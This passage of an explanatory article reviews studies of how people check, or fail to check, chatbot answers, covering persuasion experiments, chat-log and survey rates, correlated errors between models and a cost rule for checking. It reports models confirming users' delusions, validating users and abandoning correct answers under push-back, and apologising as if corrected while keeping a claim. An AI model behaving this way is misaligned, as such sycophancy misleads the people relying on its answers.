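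Jones and colleagues also found that people with a higher need for cognition were harder to persuade, though only by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability knew more of the answers but were no better at resisting the model. Both sets of experiments used questions that reward careful reasoning, so the results may not apply well to errors that people can't catch by reasoning, such as a wrong date.

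People who were more confident in a correct answer were less likely to be talked out of it. Combining their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a model arguing for a false answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in the right one, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. But participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

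People who catch errors may also work differently from those who miss them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people during three tasks. Participants ranked 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They used a chatbot based on GPT-4, in which the researchers had planted errors, including 11 altered facts from the article and 20 false details about the trip. The researchers used an algorithm to group similar sequences of actions, then compared how much the errors had influenced people's final work in each group.

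In the article and travel tasks, people who kept few of the errors tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot. One of them reported having "a rough outline in my mind". In the travel task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times in a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. Those who kept few pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text.

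People differed in a similar way on the ranking task. Some returned to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds, and its errors hurt their rankings more. Others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. A few paused for a long time before asking the chatbot, which looks like doubt, but then adopted its answer.

These patterns are suggestive at best. In the travel and article tasks, the researchers measured overreliance by counting the planted errors left in the final text, so people who paste whole paragraphs will almost automatically score badly. Most of the patterns appeared in only one task, and the researchers found them by searching 154 groups of action sequences. The study also cannot show that reading the task first prevents errors, because careful people may both read the task first and avoid errors. Liu and colleagues hope that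 software could use such behaviour to detect overreliance as it happens, but that would require testing the patterns on new people and tasks.

### Does this apply outside the laboratory?

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than it is in most ordinary use. Shaw and Nave's model was wrong about half the time and the one in the film studies almost always, while Google's AI Overviews are wrong about one time in ten. The falls in accuracy are therefore weak evidence of whether using AI makes people less accurate overall.

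Shaw and Nave's own figures suggest that access to AI often improves people's accuracy. In the first experiment, people solved about 51% of the puzzles on average with a model that was right half the time, compared with 46% without AI. If they had responded the same way to a model that was wrong one time in ten, they would have solved 67%. Access to the model would do harm only if it were wrong more than about 64% of the time. It is therefore sensible to follow an adviser that is usually reliable.

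If a model errs one time in ten, someone who follows 80% of its wrong answers will adopt eight errors in every 100 answers. People probably wouldn't become more alert if errors were rarer. Møller and colleagues' assistant was helpful for two rounds before it began to deceive, and most people who relied on it did not notice the change. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an adviser with a perfect record was the most persuasive when people had feedback. Frequent errors may even make people more suspicious than they would be in daily life.

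Critics can also object that the errors were artificial. Jones and colleagues told their model to persuade people and allowed it to say false things, and Liu and colleagues told theirs to stand by its errors when challenged. An ordinary chatbot might back down. Even Jones and colleagues' model occasionally did, and it then persuaded only 8% of the people who had disagreed with it, compared with 71% when it didn't. Their results probably overstate how convincing an ordinary mistake would be to someone who argues with the chatbot.

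This objection is much weaker against the film studies. The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, but it made the mistakes itself, without instructions to mislead anyone. People still stopped saying "I don't know". It is still unclear whether they would do so as readily with a model they had seen make mistakes, or on a subject that mattered to them.

The stakes in all of these experiments were small, such as 10 or 20 cents. People might be much more careful with a decision about a pension or a diagnosis, when an error could cost them thousands. The experiments partly support that expectation, since money and feedback made people follow fewer wrong answers, but none tested how much larger stakes would help. Time and interest also matter. Liu and colleagues gave participants 15 minutes for each task and told them to use the chatbot, while someone planning a real trip to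 Copenhagen would have more time and more interest in the answers.

Participants also had fewer ways to check than people usually have. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted to looking things up. Those experiments measure only whether people can reject a wrong answer by thinking about it, whereas at home they could also look it up. But people often don't check even when they can. Møller and colleagues' participants could open the video, yet the most common approach among those with AI was to ask the assistant without watching the part that contained the answer. They did this for 42% of the questions, and asked the assistant and then watched that part far less often.

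The finding about feedback is the most likely to hold in ordinary life, because everyday questions often resemble the experiments that gave no feedback. Jones and colleagues' participants learned the right answer within minutes, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Outside the laboratory, feedback may arrive late, be hard to interpret or never come. Someone who asks a chatbot when a museum opens will find out at the door whether the answer was right, but someone who asks why the Roman Republic fell may repeat a false answer for years and have no more reason to doubt the chatbot's next answer.

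## How often do people check answers in ordinary use?

Estimates of how often people check AI answers depend heavily on how researchers measure checking. People visibly checked facts in about 9% of a sample of ordinary conversations with Claude. When researchers put a search button next to a chatbot and tracked what people opened, people looked at another page for more than 60% of the questions.

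### Checks inside the conversation

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026), the company that develops Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January. All of them involved several exchanges. A model read each conversation and recorded whether the user showed any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use of AI. Three of these involve evaluating Claude's answers:

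| Behaviour | All conversations | No finished product | Finished product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts that matter | 8.7% | 9.2% | 5.5% | −3.7 points |
| Questions Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 16.2% | 13.0% | −3.1 points |
| Notices missing context | 20.3% | 21.0% | 15.8% | −5.2 points |

In about one conversation in eight, Claude made a finished product, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. People gave more detailed instructions in those conversations but evaluated the result less. The sample is large enough that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

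The drop is only weak evidence that a polished result makes people careless. Anthropic points out that facts may matter less in such tasks, for example in designing a web page, and that people may evaluate the product elsewhere. Someone who runs a program and sees it crash has tested it, even if they never tell Claude.

All the figures in the table miss checks that leave no trace in the conversation. A person might read Claude's answer and then find the rule on a government website, or already know enough to recognise that the answer is right. Many conversations also contain no facts worth checking, such as those about the wording of a birthday poem. The 8.7% is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how often people check.

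News reports have also misstated the figures. ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026) mistook the 3.1-point drop for the share of people who question what Claude makes. The actual share was 13%, measured across conversations rather than people.

In September 2026, Anthropic published interviews with 129 people who had signed up for its courses on using AI. When they described how they checked Claude's work, 51% mentioned comparing it with something outside the conversation, such as source documents, their own data or another person. Most were experienced users who had chosen to learn more about AI, so the figure doesn't show how the general public checks answers. The interviews do confirm that a good deal of checking doesn't appear in chat logs.

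The obstacle to checking that participants mentioned most often was lack of expertise, though Anthropic's researchers had expected it to be lack of time. One participant had watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice about plants. Participants also described 18 cases in which they had missed an error, and half of the people who described one said it had changed how they worked.

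### Treating a model as an authority

Another study of Claude conversations is easy to mistake for evidence about checking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used models to classify about 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, looking for signs that Claude might undermine people's beliefs, values or control over their actions. Two of their categories are relevant here:

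- **Reality distortion potential** means that a conversation could lead someone to form distorted beliefs about the world. In severe cases, Claude confirms delusions or provides fabricated information.
- **Authority projection** means treating Claude as a superior or definitive authority. A mild case is telling it "you're the expert on this", and a severe one is promising to submit to its wisdom completely.

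According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe reality distortion potential, and about 1 in 3,900 involved severe authority projection. Mild authority projection occurred in about 1 in 175. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard for severe cases this rare, because a moderate case that the model labelled severe would still count as a match.

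These rates do not measure how often people look up facts without checking them. Someone who asks Claude for the state pension age, copies the answer into a spreadsheet and never checks it has used Claude as a tool, so the conversation would show no authority projection. The definition of severe reality distortion could cover invented facts, but a rate of 1 in 1,300 is probably far too low to include them all, because a model that reads only the conversation can easily miss a plausible false figure.

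Sharma and colleagues found that distortion came more from Claude agreeing with what people already believed, or making overly precise claims about things nobody could know, than from invented facts. In some severe cases, people thought that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude treated everyday events as proof.

The ratings people gave Claude suggest that it is hard for people to notice their own false beliefs. People who showed signs of regretting something they had done on Claude's advice, such as sending a message it had written, tended to rate the conversation poorly, but those who appeared to adopt a false belief and act on it continued to rate their conversations favourably.

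### When a web search is one click away

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne recorded checks that don't appear in chat logs. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened Google results, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

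On each question, 62% to 64% of participants opened at least one outside page. But people differed sharply, with 82 of the 199 participants opening an ordinary web page for every question and 63 never opening one. Even counting other chatbots and AI summaries as outside sources, 28% never looked at one. Participants were not significantly more or less likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong.

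People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other pages and more likely to ask the chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to the trust people had before the task. But they measured trust afterward, so people who checked may have given lower ratings because they had found the chatbot's errors.

The researchers also tested whether a warm tone affects reliance. About half of the participants saw answers with the same content plus emojis, emotional wording and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm tone did not significantly change how often people checked answers, but it made them more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. The published estimate implies that the odds of agreeing were about twice as high (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.9). Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, so the finding about agreement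 needs replication.

Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate, probably because the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answers in search results as the wrong answers. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but many pages credit Asian elephants, which researchers tested later. A participant who saw "Asian elephants" in the chatbot's answer could search the web, find the same mistake and feel reassured.

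People probably check answers less often than this at home. The experiment put a search button below every answer. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew the researchers were recording the pages they visited, although some may have avoided the recording by using a separate window.

A record of opened pages also cannot show how people used them. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) interviewed 30 adults who had researched everyday dilemmas about science, health and food using both Google and a chatbot. With the chatbot, participants often checked whether it had summarised its sources accurately instead of checking whether independent sources agreed. This can catch a misquotation, but it still relies on the chatbot's choice of sources.

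Participants also judged sources by whether they recognised the website's name. *Who says that's true?*, the researchers' summary, adds that almost nobody challenged the chatbot, asked it for evidence or asked why it had chosen those sources. Thirty people are too few to estimate how common these habits are, but the study shows how someone can check an answer and still depend on the evidence the chatbot selected.

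### What people report in surveys

The best-known figure comes from a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking its accuracy, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI (reported in Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*). The 66% is a share of employees, not of answers, so it doesn't show how often each of them skips checking.

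Ryser and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY. Three others cover similar ground: the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a US survey described in the National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, and a survey of more than 1,000 web users by the company Exploding Topics, which Martin describes in *The AI Trust Gap*. They asked about different things:

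| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Regularly verifying AI-generated content | Under one-third |
| Reuters Institute, six countries | Consistently opening the links in AI search answers | One-third |
| Reuters Institute, six countries | Rarely or never opening them | 28% |
| National Law Review, US | Always verifying AI-generated information | 17.4% |
| National Law Review, US | Rarely or never verifying it | About 12% |
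| Exploding Topics | Always checking sources | 8% |

In the US survey, 17% of AI users said they always verify answers, 12% said they rarely or never do, and about 70% fell somewhere in between. A headline could make checking seem rare by citing only the 17%, or common by citing only the 12%.

A widely shared online claim that 92% of people do not check AI answers overlooks that large middle group. *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026) repeats the claim as "never fact-check" and credits an unnamed report from 2025. The number probably comes from subtracting the 8% in the Exploding Topics survey who always check sources. If so, the 92% includes everyone who checks often or occasionally.

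Few people would have good reason to check every answer. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% of the chatbot users described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but their trust fell to 70–80% when the information had to be correct. Errors did not always make people more cautious. About half said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in chatbots, while 31% described a significant loss of trust.

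### Why the rates differ

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot ten questions a week, in separate conversations, and look up the two most important answers on another website. Depending on the method, researchers could report very different rates for the same behaviour:

- **Chat logs** would show checks in 0% of conversations, because all of them happened elsewhere.
- **A browser record** would show checks on 20% of answers.
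- **A survey asking who always checks** would find 0% of people.
- **A survey asking who ever relies on an unchecked answer** would find 100% of people.
- **An experiment with difficult questions and a search button** might show checks on most answers, since these people look things up when they see a reason to.

People answering surveys may also misremember what they did or want to seem careful. In the US survey, 46% of AI users said they manually check the sources that AI tools provide. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, which recorded what people did, participants looked at a citation for fewer than 10% of the answers that had one. Exaggeration may explain part of this gap, but someone who opens one link in twenty can also truthfully say that they check sources.

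Self-reports can also understate checking, because people answering an open question do not mention everything they did. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only 33 described always checking its answers, though browser records show that 82 had opened a web page for every question.

The samples differ too. Anthropic's logs cover people who had extended conversations with one chatbot, KPMG surveyed employees, and Yazan and colleagues studied people willing to let software track them. So neither the individual rates nor their average can represent AI users in general.

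### Does help from a chatbot weaken people's own judgement?

Some people hand the checking itself to a chatbot, for example by asking it whether a news story is real. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested whether repeated help of this kind affects how well people judge news on their own. Over four weeks, 67 people took part in three sessions, each with the same steps:

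1. They judged whether four pairs of headlines and images were real or fake.
2. They discussed each pair with a chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged it again.
3. They judged new pairs without the chatbot.

The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. The researchers had removed the items it misclassified in advance, so its advice was nearly always correct.

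In the third step, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. People became worse at spotting fabricated news, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same. They made these judgements immediately after using the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still expecting help. However, MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* presents the decline, which made headlines, as a fall from people's performance before the study started.

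The first step of each session is a better test of lasting skill, because people had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on that step was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so people may have lost substantial skill or none. The study also had no group that judged news without a chatbot, so any decline could be due to boredom with the task. The study gives fairly good reason to doubt that the conversations taught people to detect fake news, but it does not show that they did lasting damage.

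Rani and colleagues also asked participants whether the chatbot had taught them anything. They classified 27% as people who began sceptical and came to trust it, and described them as feeling more skilled while their performance declined. However, the paper reports the decline only for the whole sample, so these people may have improved. Others noticed a change in how they worked. By the last session, one participant described being "fairly passive in this process" while the chatbot did the fact-checking. The paper quotes this person as an example of both growing scepticism towards the chatbot and growing dependence on it.

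## When is an answer worth checking, and what counts as a check?

Nobody has time to check every answer, and on some tasks a person who overrules an AI system will be wrong more often than one who accepts its answer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which worked through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results arrived. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and physicians 47%.

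A physician who always kept their own diagnosis would therefore get 47 fewer hard cases right in every 100 than one who always adopted the system's. The system was wrong in 17 cases in 100, so if both scores apply to the same mix of cases, the physician can have been right when the system was wrong in at most 17. Even then, the system would have been right in 64 cases where the physician was wrong.

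The study is good evidence about diagnosis in simulated cases, but it does not show that the system would improve care. Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and did not measure what happened to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

### Should the answer replace your own reasons?

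Philosophers have long argued about how far a layperson should defer to an expert. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies that debate to AI systems with a demonstrated advantage over the user in some field, which he calls artificial epistemic authorities.

According to *AI preemptionism*, the authority's answer should replace the user's own reasons. The main argument for this view is the authority's track record. Suppose a system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a user is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, they will agree on 58 and disagree on 42. The system will be right in 36 of the disagreements and the user in six. A user who always follows the system gets 90 questions right, while one who gives both answers equal weight and settles each disagreement by tossing a coin gets 75.

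Lange raises three objections, each of which he thinks is stronger for AI than for human experts:

- **The system may not know what the user knows.** A patient may have returned from a malaria region and never mentioned it. If the system is usually right, the patient may assume that it has already allowed for everything relevant.
- **Deference can trap people with a bad authority.** Someone who has replaced their own reasons with the system's answers has little left with which to notice that it is biased, especially if it also influences what else they read.
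- **The user may give up reasons and get none back.** A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis loses the connection between the conclusion and the evidence for it.

Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, in which the system's answer counts as a strong reason but the user weighs it with everything else they know. On this view, users should defer by default but reconsider if the question lies outside the field in which the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account.

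A preemptionist can reply that people are bad at recognising these exceptions and will use them as excuses to keep their own opinions. Lange admits that the account is demanding, but it leads to the same conclusion as preemptionism whenever none of the exceptions applies. In the example above, a user who weighs both opinions correctly will still side with the system every time, because the system is right in 86% of disagreements.

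But users who weigh their own evidence alongside the system's answer, instead of replacing it with that answer, can learn which answers to check, even when they should not overrule the system. The system is right 93% of the time when it agrees with the user and 86% when it disagrees, so a disagreement doubles the chance of an error, from 7% to 14%. This makes the total evidence view more useful, most of all for general-purpose chatbots, which people often consult in fields where no one has tested them. Lange thinks that few current AI systems qualify as authorities, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

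### A rule for deciding

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong
- *d*, the chance that the check catches the error if there is one
- *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer
- *c*, the cost of the check, including time

Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, it is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because the check itself adds *c* and may miss the error. Subtracting the second from the first shows that checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

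Take a traveller who asks a chatbot whether their passport meets the entry rules before booking a $2,000 trip that they cannot cancel, and a homeowner who asks whether they can put latex paint over old latex paint before a $500 job. Each could spend about $10 worth of time on a check that would catch 80% of errors. The error rates here are assumptions:

| Question | *p* | *d* | *L* | *p* × *d* × *L* | *c* | Check? |
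|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport rules | 0.05 | 0.8 | $2,000 | $80 | $10 | Yes |
| Paint | 0.002 | 0.8 | $500 | $0.80 | $10 | No |

The traveller gains $70 on average by checking, while the homeowner would lose $9.20.

Usually *p* is the unknown. An organisation can measure it for a task it repeats, but someone asking a single question cannot. The rule is still useful, because the user only has to judge whether *p* is above the break-even point, *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*). For the traveller this is 0.625%, or one error in 160 answers. Entry rules vary by nationality and change often, so the traveller can be fairly sure the risk is higher. The homeowner's break-even point is 2.5%, and a model is very unlikely to get such a common question wrong one time in 40.

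Even within one subject, *p* can vary greatly with the type of question. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London tested up to 33 models on climate questions. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style questions correctly, but the strongest got only 71–77% right when they had to say whether a piece of evidence supported a scientific claim. Models averaged 33.8%, about the same as guessing, when asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects. Average accuracy also differed by language, at 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so the models gave almost twice as many wrong answers in Swahili.

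In an article for Bocconi University, Tanise Pagnan Ceron suggests sorting requests by what the model has to supply. Paraphrasing or translating the user's own text is relatively low-risk because the user has already provided the content, while explaining a concept or retrieving a fact is high-risk. This is a sensible first guess at *p*, but it leaves out *L*, since a mistranslated dosage is more dangerous than a wrong date in a pub quiz.

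The rule also assumes that a check never leads anyone to reject a correct answer. Suppose the homeowner's check wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers. In 1,000 such questions, it would catch one or two errors and reject about 20 correct answers. When errors are that rare, the check could do more harm than the model's errors. An average also doesn't describe everyone's situation. A traveller who could not afford to lose $2,000 should count the loss as more than $2,000, and so should anyone whose mistake would harm somebody else.

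### Why rare errors are hard to catch

People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so *d* is not a fixed property of a check. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report the pointer's occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, which psychologists call a decline in vigilance.

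People miss rare things more often, even when they are not tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom found anything learned to give up sooner, since "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer.

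Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe showed radiologists the same set of mammograms in two settings. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in a session where half of the cases had cancer, and 30% when the researchers slipped the cases into their ordinary work, where cancer is rare.

If the miss rates from the tool search applied to AI answers, a reader who checked 1,000 answers with 100 errors would catch 84 and miss 16. If a better model made only ten errors in 1,000 answers, the reader would catch seven and miss three. The better model would still be safer because fewer errors would get through, but the same amount of checking would catch far fewer errors. Boredom is therefore partly a reasonable response to checking that has become less useful.

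Finding a false sentence in a report differs from finding a hammer in a picture, so these exact rates probably won't carry over. The comparison fits best when someone reads through an answer looking for anything wrong. It probably fits less well when the check is a definite step, such as comparing a figure with the original table, because the reader does not have to decide when to stop looking.

### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

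When an answer is important enough to need a thorough check, checking it may take as long as doing the work without AI. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) makes this argument about law. Lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, and models are neither transparent nor tied to reality. The paper concludes that any gain in efficiency brings a greater need to verify the output by hand, so the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. Above the Law, a legal news site, quotes its central point: "The more important the output, the more important it is to verify its accuracy." Law Journal Newsletters (2026) adds that checking takes little work for low-stakes tasks but a lot for core legal work.

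*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, argues that there is no paradox. It says lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and partners' drafts, so checking a model's draft is not a new duty, and editing a reasonable draft is faster than starting from nothing. It criticizes Yuvaraj for relying on dated studies and on general-purpose chatbots, which it says no lawyer should use for research, and for overestimating people's accuracy. It says some litigators have long cited cases they have not read.

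A reader with more than 30 years in practice defended Yuvaraj in the comments, arguing that lawyers use general-purpose chatbots whether or not they should. The reader added that a colleague may misread a case in a memo but will rarely cite one that does not exist. A lawyer may spend a long time trying to find a nonexistent case.

An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a research memo takes five hours by hand. A model drafts one in 15 minutes, citing 12 cases, and the lawyer needs 20 minutes to read each. That takes four and a quarter hours in total and saves 45 minutes. If three of the cases are fictitious and the lawyer spends half an hour looking for each, the saving falls to 15 minutes, and the lawyer still has to replace them. A good case database can show much faster that a citation matches no real case. Most of the remaining time then goes on reading real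 cases, which a careful lawyer would have done anyway.

Verification cancels out the benefit only if it takes about as long as doing the work without the model. That is plausible when the lawyer must read everything the model read, but not when an answer is hard to find and easy to confirm, such as the one clause in a 200-page contract that mentions flooding. Confirming that no clause mentions flooding takes much longer. The critique in Slaw objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long lawyers take, but it gives no timings either. Without them, the paradox is better treated as a warning to count checking time than as an established fact about legal work.

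### Is a second model an independent check?

Checking would take much less effort if another model could do it. Pagnan Ceron describes a friend who planned to ask ChatGPT for the proportions of his ageing dog's new diet, then compare its answer with one from Claude or DeepSeek to estimate the accuracy. A check is independent if it isn't expected to repeat the error it is meant to catch, so whether this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

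Imagine two models that are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. Suppose that they then give the same false answer one time in five. Now compare them with two models whose errors overlap: the second repeats 60% of the first's errors, and otherwise errs only where the first is right. In 1,000 questions:

| Outcome | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
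|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2 | 60 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 8 | 0 |
| Only the first right | 90 | 40 |
| Only the second right | 90 | 40 |
| **Chance that a shared answer is right** | **99.8%** | **93.5%** |

The last row divides the number of questions both models get right by the number on which they agree (810 ÷ 812 and 860 ÷ 920). Agreement cuts the risk of error from 10% to about 0.2% in the independent case, but only to 6.5% in the overlapping case, even though the models agree more often there and may seem more reassuring.

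The table also gives a value for *d*. The second model disagrees with 98 of the first model's 100 wrong answers if their errors are independent, but with only 40 if their errors overlap, which makes *d* 0.4. Even then, a second opinion could still be worth having because it is so easy to get. For the traveller with the $2,000 trip, it is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $2,000 = $40, but it should not replace the better check, which is worth $80.

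Real models' errors overlap considerably. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined several collections of test results, the largest covering 349 models. In one collection, every question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. The actual rates were substantially higher, reaching 97% for a pair in which one model was based on the other. Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, but so did accurate models in general. The best models are therefore less independent than you might expect from their different brands.

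*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. But in the study, weaker models that shared a mistake could outvote a stronger one.

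Correlation has a similar effect on panels of AI judges, which developers use to grade other models' answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". Statisticians calculate the effective number of measurements in an average as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the actual number and *r* is the correlation between any two. Nine measurements count as only two when *r* is about 0.44.

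The evidence does not fully support Pagnan Ceron's conclusion that, because developers train their models on much of the same web text, a second model will most likely be wrong whenever the first is. The 87% figure describes which wrong answer models choose when they fail, not how often they fail together. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. And if two models failed independently 10% of the time but gave the same false answer in 87% of their joint failures, a shared answer would still be right 98.9% of the time. Failing on the same questions weakens a second opinion most, but that rate is much harder to find for any two current chatbots. The tests were also multiple-choice, which makes models more likely to give the same answer than when they can answer freely.

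The overlap probably varies with the type of error. Two models asked for an obscure dissertation title may each invent a different one, which shows that at least one is wrong. If both have learned an outdated pension rate or a popular myth from the same websites, they are both likely to repeat it. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement. In both columns of the table, the first model is wrong on about half of the questions where the two differ, compared with 10% of all questions.

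Web pages can fail in the same way, as when many sites repeated the chatbot's mistake about animals and mirrors. To judge whether a check is independent, it helps to ask whether it goes back to the same source as the answer. The dog's owner could compare the proportions with a vet's feeding guide. A second model might help find that guide, as long as the owner then reads the guide itself.

### Asking "are you sure?"

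The easiest check is to ask the same model whether it is sure, but its response is not a reliable sign of whether the answer was right. Experiments show that models often withdraw correct answers when asked this.

For the UNESCO and University College London report, researchers challenged correct climate answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and made-up evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and the researchers could push a few into endorsing claims such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

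About 80% of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement. That figure covers only the answers that changed, not all correct answers. Combined with the fall in accuracy, it implies that models abandoned between a quarter and a third of their correct answers at the first challenge.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, looked more closely at what models do when a user objects. They put 2,310 scenarios to each of 14 models, in which a simulated user challenged an answer with varying force, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Another model classified the 32,340 replies:

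| What happened to the original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Kept | 65.0% |
| Softened | 18.4% |
| Dropped | 15.1% |
| Replaced with another claim | 1.5% |

Models were much more accommodating in tone than in substance. They validated the user in 85% of replies, for example by praising or agreeing with them, and apologised in 33%. Yet 59% of replies with an apology kept the original claim, not far below the 68% of replies without an apology. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may think the model has corrected itself when its answer hasn't changed.

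The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, a much smaller model, did so in 40%. Larger models did not consistently keep their claims more often, so a user cannot predict how a model will respond from its general ability. The classification is approximate. The grading model and a human expert chose the same one of the four outcomes for 71% of a sample, though they agreed more often on whether the model had broadly kept or given up its claim.

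Alnasser and colleagues found that models gave in less than they did in the climate test, probably in part because the researchers challenged each answer only once and never with fabricated evidence. They also cite an earlier experiment in which models reversed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

These experiments provide much more evidence about right answers than wrong ones. The climate researchers challenged only correct answers, and about 96% of the factual answers in the other study were initially correct. To know whether a reversal is a useful warning, a user would also need to know how often the model reverses its wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and, when challenged, reverses 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. In 100 answers, it would reverse 27 right ones and six wrong ones. About 18%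 of the answers it reversed would have been wrong, compared with 6% of the answers the model kept. A user who accepted every reversal would go from 90 right answers to at most 69.

In this example, a reversal is a reason to check another source, but the original answer is still much more likely to be right than wrong. Asking again in a new conversation avoids the pressure to agree, because the user's doubts are not part of that conversation, but the model can still repeat the same error. It is better to ask for something the user can check without the model, such as the name of the official document that sets the passport rule and the relevant section.

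## How do software teams check what a model tells them?

Programmers can test much of what a model tells them by running it. A program that calls a missing function stops with an error, whereas someone who copies the wrong year for a treaty into an essay gets no warning. Software teams also had test suites and code review long before language models, to catch human mistakes.

A coding answer usually contains several factual claims, and successfully running the program confirms only some of them. One of the most common claims is that there is a suitable package, a bundle of code that other programmers have published for reuse.

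| What the model claims | How a team can find out |
|---|---|
| A package or function exists | Look it up in the package registry or the documentation |
| The function behaves a certain way in a certain version | Read the documentation for that version and try a small case |
| The code is secure | Scan and review it, which can find weaknesses but cannot prove there are none |
| A bug has a certain cause | Reproduce the bug, change only the suspected cause, and see whether the bug disappears |
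| The tests pass | Run them |

The last claim, that the tests pass, is the easiest to confirm and the easiest to overrate. Passing tests show only that the program's behavior matched the expected results, so it matters where those expected results came from.

### What decides whether a program is right?

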